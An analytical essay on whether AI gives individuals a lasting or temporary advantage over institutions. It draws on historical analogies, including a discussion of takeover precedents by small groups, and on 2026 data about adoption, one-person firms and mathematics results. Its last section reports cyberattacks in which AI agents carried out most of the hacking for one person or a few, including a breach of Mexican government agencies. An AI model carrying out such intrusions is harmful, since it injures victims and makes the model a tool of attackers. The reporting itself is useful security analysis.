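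Violent groups also usually do badly with the most advanced technology. Stiles (2023) explains in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People* that they lack the resources to develop complex technology, so they buy, steal or repurpose what already exists. A mature product also suits them because its price has fallen, the manufacturer has fixed its worst faults, and many people know how to use it. The hijackers of 11 September 2001, for example, used box cutters and ordinary airliners.

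The AK-47 shows how long such a tool can remain dangerous. It began as a closed technology when the Soviet army adopted it in 1949. Factories in the Soviet bloc, Egypt and China then made it in enormous numbers, and rebels around the world acquired it. It was cheap, light and very reliable, and it let a small unit match government soldiers in a close fight. The rifles last for decades, and no government could recall those that had already spread. According to Stiles, the AK-47 and its offshoots still kill an estimated quarter of a million people a year.

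Armies adapted. Stiles reports that the rifle's use against them is declining and that fewer soldiers die, thanks to better body armour and medical care. Civilians don't wear body armour, so their danger has hardly changed. Guerrilla forces with thousands of members achieved most of the rifle's military success, so it is a better example of lasting power for rebels than for lone individuals.

If Cronin's theory applies to AI, a new frontier model would be less worrying at release than a few years later, when an open-weight model can do the same things cheaply on ordinary hardware. Defenders would have some time to prepare. But AI might shorten the delay, because a technology matures partly as ordinary people learn to use it, and beginners can ask an AI system how to use it. Cronin already sees private actors performing tasks that once needed an army, "not at the same level of competency,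 but good enough to kill".

The great majority of the 1,291 bombings in her data happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Hammes takes this to show that attacks followed the spread of production, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A circle of that radius covers about 70,000 square miles, more than the area of England and Wales. Factories also tended to be in industrial regions, where most of the workers, targets and newspapers were. To show that access to dynamite made the difference, one would have to compare the share of bombings that happened within 150 miles of a factory with the share of the population that lived that close.

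### Hobbies that became industries

Power to build things has followed a different pattern. In *The Master Switch* (2010), the law professor Tim Wu argues that communications technologies move from "somebody's hobby to somebody's industry". At first, a new technology is open to anyone and attracts idealists. Then customers tire of poor quality, and established companies fear losing income. A powerful businessman takes control, often with the government's help. He provides a better service but closes the industry to outsiders. Eventually a new invention opens it again.

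American radio seems to fit the pattern of power shifting to small actors and back. By 1906, a hobbyist could order a simple wireless set by post for less than $10 and transmit without a licence. Amateurs sometimes interfered with naval messages, and the sinking of the Titanic in April 1912 persuaded Congress to act. The Radio Act of that year required licences and confined most amateurs to wavelengths below 200 metres, which experts considered almost useless. The amateurs then discovered how far short waves could travel, and in 1923 an American and a Frenchman exchanged messages across the Atlantic on a wavelength of about 110 metres. Companies and governments soon wanted those wavelengths for themselves.

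Broadcasting was also open to small groups at first. Harvard Law School's *Tim Wu looks at the rise and fall of information empires* recounts that in the 1920s a radio station cost little to start, and clubs, churches and schools owned some of them. The Radio Act of 1927 created a federal commission to decide who could use which frequency. The commission favoured well-equipped commercial stations, and many colleges gave up broadcasting. By the mid-1930s, in Wu's account, David Sarnoff's company RCA and its network NBC had come to dominate the once-open medium.

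Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo (2011), in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, think this story is too simple. NBC faced serious competition from two other networks, CBS and Mutual, so no single company controlled radio. They make a similar point about the telephone. After Bell's first patents expired, independent companies entered the market. In 1907 they had 3.1 million telephones, slightly more than Bell, and in 1913 they still had 45% of the market. Some were farmers' cooperatives of the kind Wu admires, but bankers and merchants backed many others and hoped to become monopolists themselves. Television never had an amateur phase, as Wu accepts.

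Decherney and colleagues conclude that Wu has found one possible cycle among many. Their examples still show independents losing ground in two large industries, radio and telephones, but both had features that AI-built software lacks. Two radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so someone has to decide which one can broadcast. Telephone customers want to be on the network their neighbours use. A million hobbyists can write programs without interfering with one another, although they do compete for customers and computing power.

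### Protest movements online

The uprisings of 2011 made many people think that social media had tipped the balance against dictators. Tunisia's president fled in January after weeks of protests that people filmed on their phones and shared on Facebook. In Egypt, a Facebook page about a young man whom police had beaten to death helped bring crowds onto the streets on 25 January. One of its administrators, Wael Ghonim, was a marketing executive at Google with no political party behind him. The government cut off almost all of the country's internet for about five days, but the protests grew, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

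The people who had organised online didn't end up ruling Egypt. The Muslim Brotherhood, which had spent decades building a disciplined organisation, won the presidency in 2012, and the army overthrew it in 2013. In 2018 the new regime passed a law that let officials treat personal accounts with more than 5,000 followers as media outlets and block them.

Activists had also left a record of their friends and opinions on the platforms that helped them gather. Stiles notes that terrorists face the same problem, since they recruit through social media but become easier to track there. Cronin adds that surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic further strengthened authoritarian states.

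The timing differed between countries. Tunisia held free elections for years, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021. In Hong Kong, protesters in 2019 were still using smartphones and old short-wave radios to outmanoeuvre the police. It is hard to say how much any of this depended on Facebook, since crowds had overthrown governments long before the internet, and the Egyptian protests continued after the country lost internet access.

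### Cortés, Pizarro and lasting rule

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes small groups that turned a modest advantage into a conquest. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Each took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him, using the existing government before defeating it. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards succeeded partly because of their guns, horses and steel armour, but also because they had experience of conquering unfamiliar peoples, while their opponents had no experience of invaders like them.

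Many historians object that local allies, not the few hundred Spaniards, made up most of the army. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards were about 1% of his force or less. The Tlaxcalans and other allies wanted to end Aztec domination for their own reasons. On this view, the Spaniards joined a large rebellion and later betrayed it. Kokotajlo doesn't deny the allies' importance but counts the ability to win them over as one of the Spaniards' main advantages.

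The other common objection is that disease helped the conquerors win. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first accepted that the lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this qualification after reading three history books.

His best evidence for withdrawing it is a third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 with about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers in most campaigns. No epidemic helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Afonso's case shows that a small force can win without an epidemic, but not that Cortés or Pizarro could have. Holding a few ports is much easier than ruling an empire, and Afonso received more support from home than they did.

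Kokotajlo also denies having picked only the successes, and says the conquistadors had few failures. One failure was Pánfilo de Narváez's 1528 expedition, in which he led about 300 men into Florida and only four of them survived. In 1520 the governor of Cuba had sent Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated him and took over his troops.

Even the successful conquerors soon lost what they had won. The Spanish crown installed a viceroy in Mexico in 1535 and pushed Cortés aside, and rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541. Spain ruled Mexico and Peru for almost 300 years because it could keep sending governors, soldiers and priests. The nearest modern equivalent to Cortés is probably an insider who exceeds their orders, such as a general or an AI company's chief executive, rather than a hobbyist with a good AI agent.

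### How far the cases can be trusted

People remember Luther and the anarchists because they mattered, but few write about the many technologies that gave small groups nothing. Cronin's closed technologies, including jet fighters and radar, mainly strengthened states. Without a list of all important technologies, we can't tell how often such technologies give small actors a temporary advantage.

The end dates are also easy to adjust. Dynamite's period could be said to end with Britain's explosives law in 1883, the outbreak of war in 1914 or the last bombing in Cronin's data in 1934, so it lasted 3, 34 or 54 years if measured from 1880. In Egypt, the end could be the coup or the 2018 law. Someone who chooses the end date after seeing what happened can make the shift in power from almost any technology look temporary, and can say that the AK-47's period hasn't ended yet. A fairer test of AI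 would fix the measure in advance, for instance the share of new software sales that goes to firms with fewer than ten people.

An even bigger problem with comparing these tools to AI is that none of them did the work of the people who used them. People still had to preach the ideas that a press printed, and someone had to choose a target for the dynamite and carry it there. Luther, the anarchists and the Egyptian protesters all needed other people to join them, which limited what one person could do. AI agents might remove much of that limit, so individuals could gain more from them than they did from earlier tools.

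Institutions could also gain more power from AI. In Italy, anarchist violence declined partly because workers could join unions and strike, which they could do because employers needed them. If AI does most of the work, governments will have to find another way to give angry people a stake in peace.

### Which parts of the claim history supports

With these reservations, the cases support fairly well the idea that outsiders' leverage can rise quickly, though it usually did so years after the invention. The delay was more than 60 years for printing, about 13 for dynamite and roughly ten for radio, while Facebook was seven years old in 2011. Anyone who looks for a surge in individual power right after each new AI model may therefore be looking too early.

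History gives less support to the expected reason for the fall, that institutions end up using the same technology better than individuals do. The Catholic Church never matched Luther in print during his lifetime, and no police force used dynamite to defeat the anarchists. Instead, princes used armies, Congress used radio licences, and Giolitti used politics against the anarchists. Commercial broadcasting fits the temporary-advantage claim better, because the networks used radio on a scale that no church or club could afford.

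The outcome also varied with the kind of power. Small radio and telephone builders lost ground within a few decades, but rebels have kept the AK-47 for about 70 years. A new tool alone hardly ever gave outsiders the power to rule.

In most cases, individuals also ended up with more power than they had started with. A German with unpopular opinions could reach more readers in 1530 than in 1450, and an American amateur could still talk to strangers by radio after 1927. Egypt's activists may be an exception, because by 2018 the police could search years of their posts and contacts for evidence of opinions that many of them would have shared only with friends before Facebook.

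## Whether individuals gain more from AI than organisations do

The power to build is the easiest kind to measure, because people and firms leave records of what they use, spend and sell. Researchers can use those records to test whether individuals gain an early advantage and whether organisations later catch up.

### Who uses AI, and who gets the benefit

A quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The pollster Gallup found in its autumn survey that 16% of employees used AI at work every day and 53% used it at least a few times a year (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect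 from AI on their operating profit, a share that had stopped growing.

These figures seem to fit the idea that individuals gain early from AI. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reports a Gallup poll in which 65% of US workers said AI had made them more productive, while their employers lagged behind. The stalled corporate projects that Kantrowitz describes could explain why so many firms see no gain in their accounts. However, the workers were judging their own productivity, and a firm can gain from AI without being able to identify the gain in its profits.

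A bigger problem with using these figures as evidence of leverage is that most of these people work for somebody. If an analyst finishes a five-day report in four days, the employer decides what happens to the fifth day. The analyst is more productive but has no more power relative to the firm. That would change only if the analyst could leave and do alone what used to take a department. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that in a few industries that use AI heavily, output per worker is climbing fast while payrolls shrink. That looks like a gain for the firms rather than for individuals.

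Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that workers who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already. This may be because good jobs involve more of the writing and analysis that AI helps with. Either way, many of the early gains are going to people who were doing well inside institutions before AI arrived.

Large businesses lead small ones in adopting AI, the opposite of what one might expect if small groups were gaining the most. According to Lichtenberg, more than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, while growth in adoption has slowed among those with fewer than ten. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes a Census working paper covering late 2025 and early 2026, in which 18% of firms used AI but those firms employed 32% of workers. (The site's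 writers use AI.) This comparison is a bit unfair to small businesses, because many are cafés and hair salons with little use for a coding agent. Over 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, so it would be more useful to compare large and small firms in the same industry.

### How deeply people use it

Counting users also treats someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym the same as someone who runs five agents all day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using records from ChatGPT and OpenAI's agent Codex. It compared people with personal accounts, people whose employers had bought accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI employed or paid all six authors, but few outsiders could have obtained the data.

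| June 2026 | Personal accounts | Organisations' accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Share of AI-written text that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Organisations are well ahead of individuals on the first two measures, which is the opposite of what the temporary-advantage claim would suggest. But many personal users want a recipe or help with homework. The claim is about the small minority who want to build something, and they use AI heavily. Fewer than 1% of personal users used Codex, but they received about a sixth of all the text that ChatGPT and Codex generated for personal users. On average, each of them received at least 20 times as much text from Codex as a typical personal user received from ChatGPT.

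This minority is also attempting bigger projects. In December 2025, 2.1% of the personal Codex users in Johnston and colleagues' sample gave the agent at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI classifier estimated those times, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the increase is too large to be explained by classification errors. The data cover only what people requested and don't measure whether the agent succeeded.

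Organisations differ from one another as much as individuals do. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of the company's business customers, ranked by AI-written text per user, got 2.6 times as much per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as much by June. Publicly traded American companies that had bought ChatGPT for their staff were also larger and spent more on research than those that hadn't. An individual who outpaces a typical firm may therefore still be falling behind the leading firms.

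Firms can also catch up quickly once they decide to. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex. Its share of their AI-written text reached about 20% in early April and then about 75% within a month, after the company ran training sessions. OpenAI is close to the best case, because its staff know the models well and can use as much AI as they like. A change that took OpenAI four months might take a bank three years, but that is still far less than the 40 years factories needed to reorganise around electricity.

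### One person with AI against two people without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI can replace a colleague. In 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants proposed solutions to real product problems from their own parts of the business, and human experts graded the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

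The table shows how much better each group did than people working alone without AI. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The last column converts them into the rank an average member of the group would have had among 100 people working alone without AI, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Group | Improvement in quality | Equivalent rank from the bottom |
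|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 59th or 60th |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 64th |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 65th |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and took about 16% less time than a person working alone without AI. The AI also seemed to supply the missing colleague's point of view. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones, but with it both groups proposed a mixture. Karpathy's argument that AI helps individuals most relies on a similar mechanism.

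The result supports a large gain in absolute power but is weaker evidence of a gain in leverage, because Procter & Gamble could also split a pair into two people working separately with AI and get two proposals instead of one. An individual who has become as good as two employees still faces a company with about 100,000. The participants also knew the company's products and customers, and an amateur with the same AI might have done much worse. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, so a human colleague still seemed to help with exceptional work.

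The participants used models from the GPT-4 family, which could answer questions but couldn't carry out a long project. In another experiment with models of about that age, Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those working with AI wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images. Both experiments predate the agents of 2026, which could let one person do the work of far more than two, or make the person unnecessary.

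Newer research fits Narayanan's point that speeding up one task speeds up the whole project much less. Johnston and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Demirer and colleagues found that large gains on single tasks only partly carried over into final output.

### Companies of one

If AI can replace colleagues, more people should start companies alone. Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups, found in its *Solo Founders Report* (2025) that the share of new startups with a single founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. Most of that rise happened before many people used coding agents. A company with one founder can also have 50 employees. Among startups that raised money from investors, only about 17% had a single founder in 2024, so those with the most capital to spend on AI still mostly had more than one founder.

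China is encouraging one-person companies. Ma, in *How agentic AI could reshape what it means to be a founder*, reports that local governments offer them free offices and vouchers for computing power, and that Guangdong province plans 100 communities for such companies by 2028. Ma also says registrations have surged, but gives no number. A change to company law in July 2024 also made these companies easier to set up and allowed one person to own several. Someone could therefore register several companies to collect more vouchers, which would raise the count without making that person more powerful. The companies' sales and survival rates would be better evidence of leverage.

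Ma's other examples are similarly hard to judge. A lawyer's claim that his two-person firm could outperform large ones received millions of views in early 2026, but he was judging his own firm. Over 230,000 online stores use Accio Work, an Alibaba agent that finds suppliers and files customs papers. Their owners therefore depend on one of China's largest companies for work that they would otherwise need staff to do. Alibaba can raise the price, and it may learn which products sell well.

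Two celebrated companies show how much help a "one-person" business can have. The first is Base44, which lets people build apps by describing them. Maor Shlomo started it alone, and the website builder Wix bought it six months later, in June 2025, for about $80 million. By then it had eight employees, who shared $25 million of the price as a bonus for staying. Shlomo had previously founded a data company that raised over $100 million. A month after the sale, the security company Wiz found a flaw that would have let strangers into private apps built with Base44, and Wix fixed it within a day.

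The second is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that it had sales of $401 million in 2025 and that its only employee besides the founder was the founder's brother. The founder used AI to write the software, make the advertisements and answer customers, but other companies supplied the doctors, pharmacies and deliveries. The US Food and Drug Administration sent Medvi a warning letter in February 2026 about misleading claims for its drugs.

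Even so, both companies are real, and a few years earlier each would probably have needed dozens of programmers and marketers. But Medvi's sales overstate what two people can do, because much of the money pays for work that other companies' employees do. Economists avoid this problem by measuring value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. If a two-person company has $400 million in sales and pays its suppliers $340 million, it has added $60 million, which is still extraordinary for two people.

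Businesses have relied on outside suppliers for centuries, renting offices and hiring accountants, and AI is one more thing to rent. A founder who rents everything can grow very fast, but so can a competitor who rents the same things. Base44 avoided this competition by selling itself to a larger company, and OpenClaw's founder did so by joining OpenAI.

### What money buys now

Karpathy wrote in 2025 that money couldn't buy a better ChatGPT, and he expected individuals to lose their advantage once it could. The heaviest AI spending measured in detail is at OpenAI. According to the investor Tunguz, the company's median researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026. By mid-August the figure was over $600, and in November OpenAI reported $2,400. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, describes the same trend.

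The median researcher's $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, which is 2,500 times the $240 annual cost of a $20 monthly subscription. A $200 monthly plan costs $2,400 a year, as much as the researcher uses in a day. These ratios are somewhat too high, because OpenAI values its researchers' use at the prices it charges customers rather than at its own computing costs, and a subscriber who uses a plan heavily may get more than the same money would buy at those prices. If the two corrections together reduced the ratios by a factor of five, the median researcher would still use 500 times what a $20 plan costs.

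Whether this matters depends on how much more the extra spending achieves. One simple way to express that is

output = constant × (spending)^e

where e is the percentage by which output rises when spending rises by 1%. If e is 0.1, then 2,500 times the spending produces only about 2.2 times the output. If e is 0.3, it produces about 10 times as much, and if e is 0.5, 50 times as much. Nobody has measured e well, and it surely differs between tasks. A person who wants help with a tax return gets almost nothing from a second agent, whereas a drug company can use thousands of agents to test thousands of molecules.

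OpenAI's own figures weakly suggest that e isn't very high for research. The median researcher's spending rose about 170-fold between late March and the November report, while the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks only doubled. But a success rate can't exceed 100%, and researchers were also giving agents many more tasks. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote. So people were still choosing what to work on, and their attention probably limited how much the money could achieve.

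*Agentic Inequality* is the fullest account of what unequal spending might do. Sharp and colleagues think that differences in the quality and number of agents multiply one another. If a firm's agents are each twice as productive as a student's, and the firm runs 100 times as many, they do 200 times as much work, provided there is enough work for all of them. Large firms may also have private data that make their agents better, which attracts customers, who provide more data.

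Sharp and colleagues also see forces in the other direction. They describe a "pay-to-perform" dynamic, in which developers charge more for their best models, but prices are falling, and for many tasks the extra quality is hardly noticeable. Cheap agents could then be good enough for nearly everyone, and a startup could use them to run complicated operations that used to need a large staff.

An adequate agent may not be enough, though, when it has to compete with somebody else's. Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which a stronger agent negotiating for a company consistently got better deals from a weaker agent negotiating for a customer. An agent can fill in an insurance claim equally well whatever agents other people have, but its value in arguing with the insurer depends on how good the insurer's agent is. Money for a better agent therefore matters most in negotiations, lawsuits,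 financial trading and advertising, where large organisations already have an advantage.

### Falling prices

AI capabilities that only OpenAI can afford this year may be cheap in two years. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests had fallen at rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

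At the slowest of those rates, AI use that cost a researcher $2,400 a day in autumn 2026 would cost about $270 a day after one year and $30 after two. At the median rate, it would cost $48 after one year and about $1 after two. These projections are optimistic because they assume that prices for long agent projects fall as fast as prices for answering test questions. Demand for computing power could also keep prices up. Even so, within a few years an ordinary person could probably afford the work that OpenAI's agents do today.

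If organisations keep spending hundreds of times as much on AI per employee as an individual pays, the individual will always be using what organisations used a couple of years earlier. That delay doesn't matter to someone who wants to make a budgeting app, because they don't need to be first, but it could be decisive for someone who wants to be the first to discover or sell something.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is an example of such a race. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If all the agents worked the whole time, that is about 880,000 agent-hours. Someone running four agents day and night would need about 25 years to match it, or about five years with 20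 agents.

The project's cost isn't public. If an agent-hour cost $10, a figure chosen only for illustration, the project would have cost $8.8 million. If prices fell 9-fold each year, the same work would cost under $1 million after one year and about $12,000 after three. A determined amateur could afford it at that point, but someone else would already have credit for the proof.

### Who solved the mathematics problems of 2026

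Mathematics ought to be a good field for lone individuals. It needs no factory, customers or government licence, and a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Small groups produced several of the most famous results of 2026, but nearly all of those groups had a link to a leading AI company.

| Result in 2026 | Who produced it | Link to a leading AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | One mathematician with Claude | Anthropic employs the mathematician |
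| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force | OpenAI, with about 10,000 agents | OpenAI did the work itself |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force | Two mathematicians, with a lot of help from AI | Anthropic employs one of them |
| Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | The startup Physical Superintelligence | Anthropic let it use a model that isn't public |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | One researcher directing dozens of agents | Anthropic did the work itself |
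| Computer-checked classification of finite simple groups | The startup Axiom Math, with dozens of agents | None reported |

The most striking case of individual power is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach at first but, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One person working with AI solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for over 160 years, although he is an insider at the company that made the model.

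Physical Superintelligence is a startup, so it is closer to an outsider. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's research system found a proof about the limits of quantum computers on the third day of a run. The system used a model that Anthropic hadn't released. A small group can therefore do remarkable work if a large company gives it access to the best tools, but the company chooses which groups get access.

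The second Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence for small teams. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who is not at an AI company, showed that the equations can blow up with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Their result is stronger than OpenAI's because zero force is a special case of a smooth force. Two people thus went further than 10,000 agents had ten weeks earlier, although Alpöge worked at Anthropic.

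According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the two months before couldn't have influenced its model. Whoever is right, a company with 10,000 agents can overtake the person who thought of an approach if it gets even a hint that the approach is promising. Individuals who depend on a company's AI to develop their best ideas also have to trust the company not to look at what they type.

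AI companies can also go through a whole field before anyone else gets the model. In October, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Anyone could have typed those prompts, so the company's advantage was its access to the model. When OpenAI releases a model that good, outsiders will be able to use it on the problems that are left.

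Axiom Math is the exception in the table. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to turn a human proof of about 15,000 pages into one that a computer could check. But Axiom is a company with investors, and its agents were checking a known theorem rather than finding a new one. Famous results are also a biased sample. A student who uses a public model to settle a minor question doesn't make the news, and there may be thousands of such students. The table therefore shows who gets to the most closely watched results first, but is a poor guide to how much individuals gain on other problems.

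### Measuring leverage directly

Most of the available data measure how much AI people use, when what matters is how much it helps them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes a way of testing this, which it calls a centaur evaluation. Testers measure the output Y of a person and an AI system working together:

Y = f(K, L)

K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. Setting L to zero gives the result for AI alone, and setting K to zero gives the result for the person alone. Testers can change one and keep the other fixed to measure how much an extra dollar of computing or an extra minute of human time adds.

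Running such a test with both small and very large budgets could distinguish the two ways the individual's advantage might end, but nobody seems to have done it. The scores below are invented and are out of 100. The small budget is an ordinary subscription, and the large one is what an OpenAI researcher uses.

| Who does the task | Advantage still open | Money has closed it | AI no longer needs the person |
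|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AI alone, small budget | 50 | 55 | 89 |
| Person with small budget | 70 | 72 | 90 |
| Person with large budget | 74 | 95 | 92 |

In the first column of scores, the large budget adds only four points, so a skilled person with a subscription can compete with almost anyone. In the second, it adds 23 points. In the third, the large budget adds very little, and the person adds only one point to what a cheap AI system scores alone. Testers could repeat the same tasks every six months to see which column the real scores are moving towards.

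These scores measure the quality of a single piece of work, but firms may win by producing more work rather than better work. To find out, economists could track very small firms' share of value added, rather than sales, in markets chosen in advance. A rising share would mean that small groups were gaining on large ones. If the share rose and then fell while small firms' use of AI kept growing, that would be good evidence that their advantage was temporary. If it never rose, that would be evidence against their gaining an advantage at all.

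A third measure, from mathematics, is the time between a company's first success with an unreleased model and an outsider's success on a similar problem with a public model and a budget of, say, $1,000. If that delay grew from six months to two years, insiders would be extending their lead, even if outsiders could do more every year. This measure is hard to distort because a computer can check the proofs.

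The evidence so far is mixed. Only 37% of firms see any effect on profit from AI, while there has been a twelvefold rise in personal Codex users attempting day-long tasks, which suggests that some individuals are still gaining on typical organisations. But spending at OpenAI is growing rapidly and the gap between leading and typical firms is widening, which suggests that the best-equipped organisations are already pulling ahead of both. An individual's leverage could therefore rise relative to a regional bank and fall relative to OpenAI in the same year.

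Official statistics will be slow to resolve this. The Census Bureau counts American businesses without employees and records what they earn, which is roughly the data needed on one-person companies, but it publishes the results about two years later. If the advantage is as brief as some proponents expect, it could end before the 2026 figures come out.

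## Lone attackers and the balance of attack and defence in computer security

Official statistics on hackers are even scarcer than those on one-person companies, but victims, AI companies and security firms have described enough attacks to show what a few people with AI agents can now do.

### Three attacks by very few people

| Attack | Attackers | Targets entered | Cost or skill | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
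| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | One person or a small group | Nine government bodies | AI carried out about 75% of the remote activity | Theft of hundreds of millions of records |
| Companies, reported in June 2026 | One novice | 14 companies | Vague requests that took little skill | Breaches at all 14 |
| Company websites, from late September 2026 | One hacker | Sites of over 100 companies, out of more than 1,200 sites tried | About $5,000, or $50 per success | Little, according to the companies that replied |

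The Mexican breach did the most harm. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the attackers took 195 million identity and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and millions of property records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the identity and tax records probably include duplicates, companies or people who have died. Gambit Security, which investigated the breach, expected recovery to take weeks to months. It described the attackers as a small group, while SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* attributes the breach to a single hacker. Either way, very few people did work that used to take a larger group.

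The novice's case is more informative about skill. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the AI agents did all the legwork, but the hacker's inexperience still left serious gaps in the operation.

In the October case, the hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to spend that long on each of 100 sites. The agents did it in about three weeks, while also trying more than 1,000 other sites without success. The $5,000 covers only the AI, but many teenagers could raise that much.

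A hundred break-ins don't necessarily do much harm, though. The farm equipment maker Deere told Reuters that it had no sign of anyone reaching sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hacker had entered a separate site with product support pages. Companies have reason to play down breaches, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. In September, Gambit described another series of AI-driven attacks that reached only 25 companies but yielded at least 600,000 credit card records.

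Security researchers are also more likely to catch careless hackers. Snorre Fagerland of the company NorForge found the October hacker because they had accidentally left the software that ran the agents open to the internet. Fagerland found about two dozen malicious users of that software in the same way, but would have missed anyone who had secured it properly.

### What the incident counts show

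*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website run by the security writer Daniel Miessler, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credible sources suspect they did. It lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 from 2025 and 79 from 2026. In the rest, it only assisted a person, for example by writing messages or faking a voice.

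These are counts of published reports, which could grow faster than the attacks themselves. AI companies now look for misuse and publish what they find. Reporters and security firms have more reason to mention AI than they did in 2023, because it attracts readers and customers. But many attacks never become public. An AI company can examine the requests its own customers send, but not what a hacker does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, says the site has definitely missed some attacks and got others wrong.

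The site grades 146 of the cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers as sources. Each entry covers a whole operation, so a hacker who breaks into 100 companies counts the same as a swindler who makes one fake phone call. All five entries for 2023 involve fake voices or faces, which most people would call fraud rather than hacking.

The site's headline totals don't separate individuals, gangs and states, but the names of the 2024 entries allow a rough count. Ten of the 27 involve groups or workers that investigators have linked to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Several others involve organised criminals such as the ransomware gang Black Basta. Most of the remaining entries are impersonation scams, where the attacker might be one person or a large criminal business. Two entries from early 2025 concern Japanese teenagers,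 but the evidence that they used AI has the lowest grade.

There is no reliable figure for the share of AI-assisted attacks that lone individuals carry out. The best comparison covers all cyberattacks in 2024, with or without AI. The Week's *Who are the new-wave hackers bringing the world to a halt?* cites an estimate that criminals seeking money were behind about half and states behind about a third. If AI mainly helped individuals, their share should rise over time, but *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that established criminals and states are using AI agents too.

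### Whether attackers still need skill

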